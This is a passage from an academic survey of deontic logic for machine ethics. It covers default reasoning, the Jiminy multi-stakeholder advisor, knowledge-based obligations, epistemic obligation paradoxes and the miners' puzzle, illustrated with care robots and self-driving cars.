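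- It is triggered if its premise follows from the background facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the set.
- It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions contradict its own conclusion.
- It is defeated if a triggered default with higher priority supports something incompatible with its conclusion.

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Roughly, a set is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. In the example there are four sets to test:

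| Defaults in the set | Defaults that are binding | Proper scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue Max | No |
| Meet Emma | None | No |
| Rescue Max | Rescue Max | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

The only proper scenario is the one in which you rescue Max, so that is what you ought to do.

Suppose that two patients, Ann and Beth, ring for the robot at the same time with equally urgent needs, and neither call has priority over the other. There are two proper scenarios, one for each patient. Horty offers two accounts of what the robot ought to do. On the conflict account, it has every duty that appears in at least one extension, so it ought to go to Ann and it ought to go to Beth, although it can't do both. On the disjunctive account, it has only the duties that appear in every extension, so it ought to go to Ann or Beth.

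(*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which describes agents that learn such reasons from feedback, attaches the two names the other way round, as does *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. That can't be right, because duties that appear in every extension never conflict with each other.)

The disjunctive account is easier to act on, while the conflict account keeps the robot's duty to Beth, which could explain why it should apologise to her. Neither account determines which patient the robot should help, but both avoid deontic explosion because each duty comes from a single consistent extension.

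Horty also allows defaults about priorities, so priorities can change with the situation. For example, a hospital robot could rank privacy above reporting on most days and reverse the order during an outbreak.

A reason can be defeated by a stronger opposing reason, which philosophers call rebutting, or by information showing that it doesn't support its conclusion, which they call undercutting. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and then Rachael tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other things. Eric's word is no longer a good reason to think that Tweety is a bird, though Rachael hasn't given you any reason to think that it isn't. Similarly, if the robot discovers that a note reading "don't call my daughter" belongs to another patient's file, the note gives it no reason to avoid calling its own patient's daughter.

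Nair and Horty use undercutting to argue against the popular idea that practical reasoning consists of weighing reasons for and against. They add that an agent has to settle some questions before it weighs anything. Suppose an agent decided that it ought to rescue Max and that it ought to meet Emma before working out whether it could do both. Since "ought" implies "can", it might infer that it can do both.

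An agent may also need to make a judgment when its store contains no matching reason. Suppose you have $15, and have promised to lend a friend $5 tomorrow and give another $5 to charity. You ought not to spend $7 on a film tonight, yet neither promise is about films. Some philosophers hold that every "ought" needs its own reason, so they have to explain how your promises produce a reason against the film. In Horty's theory, the judgment follows directly from your promises and how much money you have.

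Nair and Horty admit that existing theories don't deal adequately with how reasons add up. Under the definition of defeat given above, one strong reason beats any number of weaker ones, because it is compared with each of them separately. A robot that ranked "finish the task you were given" above "bring a patient water" would finish its task even if twenty patients were thirsty.

### The Jiminy advisor

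Horty's theory describes a single reasoner, but a machine usually has to satisfy several stakeholders who disagree. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that combines all their norms and recommends what to do.

The advisor uses formal argumentation, in which a program builds arguments from facts and norms and records which arguments attack which. Arguments from equally ranked norms can defeat each other, but facts defeat duties, and so do permissions, because they express exceptions. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members. The largest such sets are the extensions used in the example below.

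In that example, a smart speaker in a home records something that suggests a serious danger to society. Its manufacturer is a registered company in Norway. The stakeholders supply six norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | The speaker should comply with the law |
| Law | Anyone doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation |
| User | A device that collects user data should protect privacy |
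| User | A device with information about a grave danger should report it |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects a grave danger should collect data without explicit permission |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

The designers also specify which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy, for instance, conflicts with reporting the danger, with collecting data without permission and, more surprisingly, with complying with the law. The advisor then looks for an agreement at four levels:

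| Level | What the advisor considers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's norms separately | Comply with the law, or protect privacy, or collect data |
| 2 | Everyone's arguments together | Collect data and report, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Everyone's norms together, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report, or collect data and report, or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
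| 4 | The same, with a ranking of the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

At level 2, the argument for complying with the law is eliminated. The argument for collecting data defeats it, and the only argument that could defend it, the one for privacy, also defeats it.

At level 3, the advisor can combine the manufacturer's norm about registration with the legal norm about the GDPR to derive that the speaker should comply with the GDPR, which neither stakeholder's norms could establish alone. The new argument defeats the one for collecting data, so complying with the law becomes an option again. But there are now three options instead of two, so combining the norms has made the disagreement worse. In another version, however, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy, and combining the norms then settles the disagreement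 in favour of complying with the law and reporting the danger.

At level 4, the advisor applies its own rules about who takes priority. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data. It also outranks the user if there is a grave danger; otherwise, the user outranks the law. Since there is a grave danger, the law comes first. The argument for complying with the law now defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. Privacy was the only objection to reporting, so the speaker should also report.

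The explanation for the user retraces these steps. If the user asks why the speaker didn't protect her privacy, the answer is that the duty to comply with the law overrode the duty to protect her privacy, because the speaker had detected a danger and the law takes priority in dangerous situations. If she asks why it reported her, the answer includes a norm she supplied herself. Liao and colleagues argue that ordinary people need this kind of explanation because a formal proof, which might satisfy a regulator, wouldn't mean much to them.

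The outcome depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose instead that the speaker has established that there is no danger, so the user outranks the law. By Liao and colleagues' definitions, it should then protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but its general duty to comply with the law is overridden. This is odd, since the GDPR is a law, and it happens because the designers entered privacy and legality as opposites.

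If the speaker doesn't know whether there is a danger, the rule that favours the user doesn't apply, because it requires the fact that there is none. This avoids the closed-world mistake of treating an undetected danger as absent, but it leaves the user and the law unranked, so the conflict remains. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor could leave the choice to the machine, or recommend the duties from a largest possible group of extensions that don't conflict. They don't think there is one right way to choose such a group.

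### Who sets the priorities?

In both theories, the verdict in a hard case depends on a ranking that somebody has to supply. Liao and colleagues take the advisor's ranking rules as given and say that where the rules come from depends on the application. They reject a single fixed order of stakeholders because people may not agree on one.

An earlier version of the system, described in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), shows how sensitive the result can be. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana for fun and has to decide whether to call the police. The legal norms support calling them and promote legality and health. The family's and manufacturer's norms oppose it and promote health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and doing good to consumers. The example ranks legality first among the values and health last.

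To compare the two sides, the system has to turn a ranking of single values into a ranking of sets, and the method it uses can determine whether the house reports the child. Under one method, side A ranks at least as high as side B if every value in B is matched by a value in A that is at least as important. Legality is the most important value, so the police side wins. Under another method, A ranks at least as high as B if B includes some value that is no more important than any value in A. Both sides include health, the least important value, so they tie.

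The 2023 advisor has some protection against abuse. Stakeholders can inspect each other's norms, and none can use its own duties or permissions to trigger a ranking in its favour. But the advisor's ranking rules depend on whether there is a grave danger, so whoever decides that also decides whether the law or the user takes priority. Liao and colleagues enter the danger as a plain fact in their example, but acknowledge in a footnote that people could dispute whether something counts as a threat.

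The stakeholders have to foresee the morally sensitive situations, but they don't settle every conflict before the machine is switched on. In a short summary of the system, Liao and colleagues explain that this is because stakeholders change over a machine's lifetime. Keeping their norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a stakeholder and to see who supported which decision.

This is a good reason for keeping the norms separate, though it doesn't make any particular ranking legitimate. Another practical problem is that the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next, so for self-driving cars Liao and colleagues suggest starting at level 1 and moving up only while time remains. According to Dyoub and colleagues, Marek Sergot argued that an earlier argumentation model of a dilemma about diabetic patients worked poorly and didn't scale. He instead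 represented the dilemma with defeasible conditional commands in answer set programming.

### A 2026 test with conflicting obligations

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measures the effects of different ways of handling conflicting obligations. A simulated rescue vehicle that can carry two people moves around a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigns it one victim to save, and any victim it doesn't reach within 45 units of time dies. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm.

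They ran five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. These are the results when crossing a hazard zone takes no extra time:

| Agent | Avoids hazard zones? | Makes extra rescues? | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | no | if they raise total utility | 63.3% |
| Deontic | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | if they raise total utility | 50.7% |
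| Dutiful | yes | if they raise total utility and it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent effectively has a fixed order of priorities: avoid hazards, then save the assigned victim, then help others. It can pass one victim because the assigned victim would die if it made a detour, and then make a detour for another once the assigned victim is on board. Although it puts the assigned victim before others, it saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

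The dutiful agent failed to save the assigned victim on about 19% of the maps because its rule against entering hazards has no exception for saving a life. The amoral agent's runs show that the vehicle could have saved that person every time. Whether the rule should have such an exception depends on why the zones are off limits, which the simulation doesn't represent. The vehicle should probably drive through if it risks only scratched paint, but perhaps not if it is carrying an injured passenger.

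When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues added five units of time to each step into a hazard zone, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%. Following the norm now helped the agent complete its task, but only because breaking it had become slow. The designers wrote the rules for victims and hazard zones and would have to write new ones for any other task.

### Did anyone know the rule?

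Suppose the hospital discovers that the doctor confirmed the patient's choice while she was delirious. The three-rule program still accepts her refusal, so somebody has to change the last rule:

```
informed_choice :- doctor_confirmed, not delirious.
```

A critic could say that the old rule was always false, and that nobody can know something false. There will be further exceptions, so the new rule is probably false too. On this view, the robot has never stored any moral knowledge, even if moral realism is true.

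The objection works if the rule means that every confirmed choice is an informed one. As a default, though, the rule means only that a doctor's confirmation is normally good enough, and one case of delirium doesn't refute that. Similarly, when you have a stronger reason to pull Max out of the canal, you weren't wrong to think your promise to Emma mattered. The promise is still a reason to meet her even during the rescue, which is why you should call her afterwards.

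However, this reply can make moral rules too safe. If "normally" excuses any number of failures, nothing could ever show that a default is mistaken. A designer whose robot kept ignoring sick patients could go on insisting that it is normally right to do so. (Particularists, who doubt that morality depends on general principles at all, would take this as support for their view.)

We can avoid this by testing the whole store rather than single defaults. Given the facts, the rules with their exceptions and priorities produce definite verdicts, some of which can be wrong. The robot could change its verdict without new rules when the doctor's confirmation arrived, but when the delirium came to light, someone had to correct the rules because they gave the wrong verdict. The hospital may well have known that patients' refusals matter, but it didn't know everything that can make a refusal invalid.

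## Duties that depend on what the agent knows

Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She has no way of knowing this, so it seems wrong to say that she is neglecting a duty to treat him. Then Sam's daughter Ann tells her. Uma now has a duty to treat him, or to call somebody who can, although Sam is no sicker than before and her moral rules haven't changed.

Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan developed a logic for such cases in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006). In SDL, the care robot has a duty to tell the nurse even when an out-of-date list has misled it, but in their logic it has no such duty until it knows about the harm.

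### What Uma can observe

A global history lists every event so far. An agent's local history lists only the events it observed, with a clock tick in place of each event it missed.

| Time | Event | Ann's local history | Uma's local history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam vomits | Sam vomits | Clock tick |
| 2 | Ann tells Uma | Ann tells Uma | Ann tells Uma |
| 3 | Uma treats Sam | Uma treats Sam | Uma treats Sam |

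An agent knows something if it is true in every possible global history that would give the agent the same local history. At time 1, Uma has observed only a clock tick. She would have observed the same thing if Sam were well, so she doesn't know that he is ill. She learns it from Ann's message at time 2 because the model contains no history in which Ann falsely reports an illness. If Ann might be lying, her message wouldn't give Uma knowledge.

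Each complete history also has a value. Pacuit and colleagues leave it to ethicists or courts to decide these values in general, but for this example they use the following:

| Does Sam fall ill? | Does Uma treat him or offer to? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 (she embarrasses herself) |
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |

An act *a* is good, written G(*a*), if every best continuation of the history so far includes it. An agent *i* has a knowledge-based obligation to do *a* if only *i* can do it and *i* knows that *a* is good, written K*ᵢ*G(*a*).

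Before Ann speaks, treating Sam is good, but Uma can't rule out histories in which he is well and she should leave him alone. So she doesn't know that treating him is good, and she has no duty. Ann's message rules those histories out. (The values make treatment next week as good as treatment now, so strictly they oblige Uma only to treat Sam at some point. A lower value for late treatment would fix this.)

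### Duties to inform

Ann has a duty too. She knows that her father is ill and that Uma will treat him if and only if Uma knows about the illness. Every best continuation therefore includes Ann telling Uma.

If Ann had good reason to think that Uma would refuse to help, she would have no duty to tell her. Pacuit and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone acts on the same values, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A care robot couldn't assume this about the nurses. If it wrongly inferred that one of them ignored its messages, it would conclude that it had no duty to report to her.

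In another example, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with the drug that has the best record for his condition. Nurse Rebecca knows that he is allergic to it and needs a different drug. She also knows what Uma is about to do, so she has a duty to tell Uma about the allergy and the drug he needs.

Once Rebecca speaks, Uma loses her duty to give the first drug. A knowledge-based obligation can't disappear like this, because new information only rules histories out. Pacuit and colleagues therefore rank histories by plausibility and add default obligations. An agent has a default obligation to do an act if the act is good in all the most plausible histories that fit what the agent has observed. Allergies are unusual, so at first Uma has a default obligation to give the first drug. Rebecca's message rules out the usual histories, and the second drug is better in the most plausible ones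 that remain.

So a default obligation can rest on a false belief. Until Rebecca spoke, Uma had a default obligation to inject a drug that would have harmed her patient.

### When several people could act

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. According to the well-known account Pacuit and colleagues use, at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. Later research has cast serious doubt on this account. One woman said she had stopped her husband from calling because she thought there must have been 30 calls already.

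Each neighbour knew that somebody should call. But in some of the best histories somebody else did, so by the definition no individual neighbour had even a default obligation to call. Similarly, a man has a default obligation to help a drowning boy if nobody else is on the beach, but not if 50 other people are there.

This may explain why people fail to act, but it is far too lenient as an account of their duties. Failing to call the police can lead to a death, which is far worse than the almost negligible harm of an unnecessary call. The definition can't take this into account because it uses only the ranking of the histories, not how much better one is than another or how likely each is. Ten care robots that heard the same patient fall could all conclude that they had no duty to help. Their designers could avoid this by making the nearest robot responsible.

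### The guard who ought to know

Pacuit and colleagues also describe a patient, Mary, who has a heart attack in hospital. The hospital can't plead ignorance, because it has a duty to be aware of her condition at all times. This duty itself requires knowledge, and SDL handles such duties badly.

The philosopher Lennart Åqvist showed why in 1967. Suppose there is a robbery at a bank (*r*), and the guard ought to know about it (OK*r*). The derivation below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*:

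| Step | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK*r* | The guard's duty |
| 2 | K*r* → *r* | Nobody can know a falsehood |
| 3 | OK*r* → O*r* | Step 2 and inheritance |
| 4 | O*r* | Steps 1 and 3 |

So there ought to be a robbery.

One solution is to change what the guard ought to know. Hulstijn, in *Need to Know*, replaces knowledge that something is true with knowledge of the answer to a question, such as whether there is a robbery. In a simplified version, the duty is O(K*r* ∨ K¬*r*), which implies only that there ought to be either a robbery or no robbery. But if we add that there ought not to be a robbery, SDL implies that the guard ought to know that there isn't one, which is an odd conclusion when a robbery is taking place.

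In *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, Li follows an idea of the philosopher Risto Hilpinen and treats knowledge as true belief, with only the belief inside the obligation operator O. On this account, the guard ought to know about the robbery if there actually is one and he believes in every ideal world that there is. To express this, Li evaluates formulas at two worlds at once, the actual world and the one under consideration.

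This logic also guarantees that nobody has a duty to know a falsehood. Adding that principle directly to SDL with a standard logic of knowledge would imply that people already know everything they ought to know. If people who know something always know that they know it, then the guard, who ought to know about the robbery, also ought to know that they know about it. By the principle, what the guard ought to know is true, so the guard already knows about the robbery.

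Li's solution has its own awkward consequence. In the example model's ideal world, there is no robbery, but the guard believes there is one. It therefore ought to be the case that he is mistaken, much as people in the pragmatic oddity ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

The ranking of worlds from best to worst avoids this. It can express the guard's duty as O(K*r* | *r*), meaning that he knows about the robbery in the best worlds where there is one. This implies only that, given a robbery, there is a robbery. But like Jones, the guard can't derive an unconditional duty from the conditional one.

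Åqvist (2014), in *Deontic Tense Logic With Historical Necessity, Frame Constants*, proposed a solution using a logic of duty and time. Another option is to leave such duties out. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) allows beliefs in a norm's condition but not in its content. Its logic could therefore represent Uma's duty to treat Sam if she believes he is ill, but not the guard's duty to believe that there is a robbery.

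### From logic to software agents

Rules about information often combine duty, knowledge and action. For example, a doctor ought to see to it that a patient knows her test results. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, proposed combining the three in deontic epistemic action logic, or DEAL. Its action operator, stit, means "sees to it that", so the doctor's duty is:

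O[doctor stit: K_patient *A*]

where *A* is the result. A privacy rule could forbid the doctor to see to it that anybody else knows *A* without the patient's consent. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst hoped that computers could apply such rules in organisations too large for people to keep track of who may tell whom what. They give axioms for each operator but leave most of the interactions between operators to future work.

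In *SophoLab*, a 2007 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wiegel turned DEAL into software agents that handle life insurance applications. Every piece of information has a "sphere", the context in which people may use it. For example, an applicant's medical details may go to the insurer's medical staff but not to its administrators.

Information is an agent in this system. It can notify people who have a right to know about a change, and grant or refuse requests for access. A duty is a plan that runs when the data change or someone requests them, if certain conditions hold. For example, a rise in a patient's blood sugar triggers a plan to inform the patient.

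Wiegel found that the roles, rights and duties in the insurance case could all be implemented in executable code. The plans were simple, usually with one to four variables in their conditions, but the interactions between them were hard to follow. These results are qualitative, so they don't show how reliably the agents protected privacy.

The program also lacks some important parts of the logic. It stores knowledge and belief together, so it can't distinguish a doctor who knows that a patient is healthy from one who wrongly believes it. In the logic, the doctor must see to it that the patient knows her results, but the program only sends her a message, which she may never read.

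In the basic version, agents can't ignore a duty, and Wiegel admits that this removes some of the most interesting moral questions. A later version lets an agent choose between conflicting plans, but in the worked example it chooses by the plans' order or a fixed ranking, and the plan meant for explicit reasoning is empty. In a proposition submitted with the thesis, Wiegel says that combined modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but of little use for implementing it.

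*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) also combines duty, knowledge and action in a logic, and specifies to whom each duty is owed.

### Avoiding duties by not looking

If duties depend on knowledge, Uma could avoid them by switching off her phone and never answering the door. A manufacturer could limit a care robot's duties by leaving out its fall sensor. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst raise this problem by asking whether people may arrange what they know so that nobody can hold them accountable.

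The most direct answer is that people also have duties to inquire, such as the hospital's duty to monitor Mary. But Pacuit and colleagues don't model that duty, and it doesn't fit their definition easily. A nurse would have a duty to check on Mary only if she knew that every best history included a check. On a quiet night, the best history might be one in which nobody wasted time on checks. To produce the duty, the modeller would have to give a lower value to every history without checks, even those in which nobody falls ill.

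It is more natural to say that the nurse should check because something might be wrong. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) describes a framework closer to this idea, which accounts for how an action changes what agents know and obliges them to choose actions that maximise an expectation function.

Duties to inquire also need limits. A robot that read its patients' letters would learn of many more needs, but it would violate their privacy.

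Another answer is to keep the duty and treat ignorance as an excuse. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) takes this approach to a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but doesn't know how. The doctor fails to do what she objectively ought to do, but we should excuse her. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) extends the approach to agents who act on uncertain beliefs. Separating the duty from the excuse lets us deny the excuse to people who caused their own ignorance. A program would need a record of how the agent became ignorant, since Uma knows equally little about Sam whether she switched off her phone or it broke.

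*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional duties instead. An agent has a duty to do *q* given *p* if *q* holds in the best *p*-worlds that the agent can't rule out. Before Ann speaks, Uma has a duty to treat Sam if he is ill. When she learns that he is, she can derive an unconditional duty to treat him. Grossi and colleagues call this epistemic detachment. It works like factual detachment, except that the agent must know the condition holds.

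In this logic, agents always know their own conditional duties, because those duties depend only on the worlds the agents can't rule out. If Uma switches off her phone to avoid hearing about Sam, she can't claim she didn't know that a sick neighbour would need her.

Grossi and colleagues also define an all-things-considered duty, which is roughly the duty an agent would have if it learned all the relevant facts. With her phone off, Uma has no duty to treat Sam based on her current information, but she still has an all-things-considered duty to treat him. In their own example, a president knows that there is a world war but doesn't know that enemy troops have invaded her country by land. She has an all-things-considered duty to send the army. She also has a "safe" duty to protect civilians, which she would still have whatever true information she learned.

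But her duty given what she knows is to keep her country out of the war, which she can't do because it is already in the war. The logic gives this result because her duty depends on the best worlds she can't rule out, and in those her country is at peace. Someone who stays ignorant can therefore have duties that fit only an unrealistically good situation.

### Two experiments on ignorance

*Ignorance and Moral Judgment* reports two online experiments on whether people's moral choices change with what they know. Participants decided what to do about a runaway train. The researchers varied whether participants knew how many people were in danger or, in some cases, whether acting would save them.

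| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to divert the train | Whether to make a worker fall in front of it |
| Scenarios per person | 8 | 8 |
| Participants analysed | 176 | 178 |
| Acted when fully informed | 151 | 121 (by pressing a button) |
| Effect of ignorance on choices | χ²(7) = 173.31, p < 0.0001 | χ²(3) = 24.25, p < 0.0001 |

The methods section lists a final sample of 193 for the first experiment. The low p-values mean differences this large would be very unlikely if ignorance had no effect. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes solve a puzzle to get the missing information or repair the switch. They tended to choose whichever option didn't require a puzzle. But the researchers counted anyone who ran out of time as having done nothing, which could explain part of this result.

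The second experiment compared ignorance with personal force, where participants had to push the worker instead of pressing a button. Both made people less willing to act, and the effects appeared to be independent. The researchers suggest that ignorance matters more, partly because personal force didn't affect how morally acceptable people found the act. But in their results, force did have a significant effect on those ratings (p = 0.0008).

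The researchers also conclude that ignorance made participants more "deontological" if they had diverted the train when fully informed. This conclusion depends on the researchers' decision to count diverting the train as consequentialist and doing nothing as deontological in every scenario. But a consequentialist who doesn't know how many people are on either track has no reason to divert the train. Participants may have applied the same moral principles throughout and reached different verdicts because they had different information.

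The experiments are only indirect evidence about Uma, because participants made choices under their own ignorance and didn't judge anyone else's. The researchers suggest a test that would bear on duties to inquire. When people say somebody "should have known", an experimenter could tell them the person had no way of finding out, and see whether they take it back.

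## Choosing an act when the facts are uncertain

Uma had no duty to treat Sam until she learned that he was ill. Often, though, agents know that a choice matters but not which option will turn out best. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor called Jill has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

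The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses this case to separate different senses of "ought". Objectively, given all the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. Subjectively, given what she believes, she ought to prescribe drug A. (There is also a "prospective" sense, which depends on her evidence and comes apart from the subjective one if her beliefs don't fit that evidence.)

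Jill has to consider how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely each act is to be objectively right. If she considered only the likelihood, she would wrongly reject drug A, which has no chance of being the best choice, for a drug like B, which has a 50% chance but could kill the patient. The standard method is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each act, and choosing the act with the highest total. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and the patient's death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and drugs B and C each have 0.

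### The miners' puzzle

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, derive a paradox from a similar case. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is about to flood both shafts, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one, which would send all the water down the other. The table gives the number of miners who survive:

| Act | Miners in A | Miners in B |
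|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers clearly ought to block neither shaft. But these three sentences also seem true:

1. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
2. If they are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
3. If they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.

Suppose the miners are in A. Then by sentence 2, the rescuers ought to block A. Suppose instead that the miners are in B. Then by sentence 3, the rescuers ought to block B. So either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither.

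An objectivist, who thinks "ought" always depends on all the facts, can reject that verdict. But objectivism doesn't help the rescuers, who already know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best act given all the facts and should still block neither.

A subjectivist can reject sentences 2 and 3, and accept only that the rescuers ought to block a shaft if they *know* the miners are in it. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply with the example of an adviser who has learned that the miners are in A. The rescuers say that they ought to block neither shaft, and she answers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Her answer is obviously good advice, but it is false on the subjectivist's view because the rescuers' own information doesn't support it.

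If the rescuers mean the subjective "ought" and the adviser means the objective one, they don't disagree, so it's hard to explain why she says "No". These two senses also don't cover every case. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but can see that a clay wall is about to collapse, so that only blocking A will now guarantee nine survivors. When she tells the rescuers that they ought to block A, her "ought" depends neither on all the facts nor on what the rescuers know.

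Kolodny and MacFarlane accept all the premises and reject modus ponens, the rule that *q* follows from "if *p*, *q*" and *p*. On their account, what someone ought to do depends on a body of information, which they model as the set of worlds it leaves open. To evaluate sentence 2, we add to the rescuers' information that the miners are in A and ask what the rescuers ought to do. They ought to block A, so the sentence is true. But the miners can be in A without the rescuers knowing it, and given the information the rescuers have, they ought to block neither shaft.

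Modus ponens is still safe when the agent already knows that *p*, since adding *p* to its information changes nothing. It is also safe in everyday cases where the conclusion doesn't depend on information. For example, "if the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer" and "the miners are in A" together imply that the miners have a jackhammer, regardless of what anyone knows.

For rules about duties, modus ponens amounts to factual detachment, so the puzzle supports Grossi and colleagues' requirement that an agent know the condition holds before it detaches a duty. But this requirement isn't enough by itself. If the ranking of worlds is fixed, the best worlds the rescuers can't rule out are those where all ten miners survive. The rescuers block a shaft in every one of these worlds, so it follows that they ought to block one. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by letting the ranking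 change with the rescuers' information. A world where both shafts stay open is then ideal for rescuers who don't know where the miners are, but not for rescuers who do.

Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that a theory can solve the puzzle without giving up modus ponens. In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2026) revisits Kolodny and MacFarlane's claims about information and modus ponens.

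Having many senses of "ought" is less of a problem for someone building a machine than for a theory of English, because a programmer can attach a body of information to every duty. A rescue robot could record that it ought to block neither shaft given its own information, and that it ought to block shaft A given the adviser's. It would then need a rule about whose information to act on.

### Averaging over possible worlds

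*From Actions to Obligations* builds expected value into a logic. In Giorgio Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic, every world has a number for how desirable it is, and an agent's duty depends on these steps:

1. Take the worlds that the agent can't rule out.
2. For each available act, keep only the worlds that could result from it.
3. Average the desirability of those worlds, counting each one equally.
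4. The agent ought to do the act with the highest average.

In the miners' case, a world specifies where the miners are and how many survive, and its desirability is the number of survivors. Blocking A leaves two worlds, one where the miners are in A and all ten survive, and one where they are in B and none do. Cignarale works out the case where the location is unknown. The other columns follow if we remove the worlds that the rescuers can now rule out:

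| Act | Location unknown | Rescuers learn it is A | Rescuers learn it is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | (9 + 9) / 2 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Duty | Block neither | Block A | Block B |

The duty changes even though the desirability of each world stays the same, because the agent compares the average desirability of its acts.

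The logic also has conditional duties, but they don't work like sentences 2 and 3. By Cignarale's definition, the condition must be true after the agent acts, and it doesn't reduce the set of worlds the agent averages over. So before the rescuers learn anything, it is false that they ought to block A given that the miners are in A, because blocking A still averages only 5. In effect, this is the subjectivist's solution, with the weakness Kolodny and MacFarlane pointed out.

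Ties are another difficulty. If the rescuers had to block one of the shafts, both options would average 5, so the rescuers would have a duty to block each shaft, even though they can't block both. Cignarale doesn't try to resolve such conflicts.

The most serious limitation is that every world counts equally. In Cignarale's hospital example, one drug nearly always works unless the patient is allergic to it, in which case it never does. Another works 40% of the time for everyone. A doctor who doesn't know whether her patient is allergic gets an average of 50 for the first drug and 40 for the second, so she ought to give the first. But that average of 50 is right only if half of all patients are allergic. If more than 60% were, she should give the second drug.

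Equal weights also make the verdict depend on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) objects that splitting one state into two duplicates can change which option comes out best. Suppose the designer distinguishes ten ledges in shaft B where the miners might be standing, but treats shaft A as a single location. Blocking B now saves everyone in ten of the eleven possible locations, for an average of about 9.1 miners saved. The rescuers would then have a duty to block B, even though they have learned nothing about where the miners are.

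Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would fix this and also let the rescuers act without being certain. Blocking A would be best whenever the chance that the miners are in A exceeded 90%.

### The car and the cyclist

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, evaluates acts by the norms they violate. The logic builds on a small fragment of Chellas's logic, so conflicting duties don't make everything obligatory. A norm can't require a combination such as "mail the letter or burn it", which blocks Ross's paradox.

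Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Let *e* mean that the emergency vehicle is approaching, *c* that there is a cyclist to the right of the car and *r* that the car moves right. There are two norms:

- O(*r* | *e*), with weight 1: move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- F(*r* | *c*), with weight 2: don't move right if there is a cyclist there.

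The cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but has no belief either way about a cyclist:

| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there isn't | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decision is subjectively optimal if it has the lowest worst-case cost among the situations that the agent's beliefs allow, so the car shouldn't move right. The objectively optimal decision has the lowest cost in the actual situation. The two decisions are the same if there is a cyclist, but if there isn't, the car objectively ought to move right, and not doing so delays the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

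The miners' case also fits this framework, but only if the weights reflect how bad each mistake is. If the only norms are "block A if the miners are in A" and "block B if they are in B", all three options have the same worst case. We can give those norms a weight of 1 and add two prohibitions with a weight of 9, against blocking A if the miners are in B and against blocking B if they are in A. The total weight of the norms violated then equals the number of miners who drown. In the worst case, that total is 10 for blocking either shaft and 1 for blocking neither.

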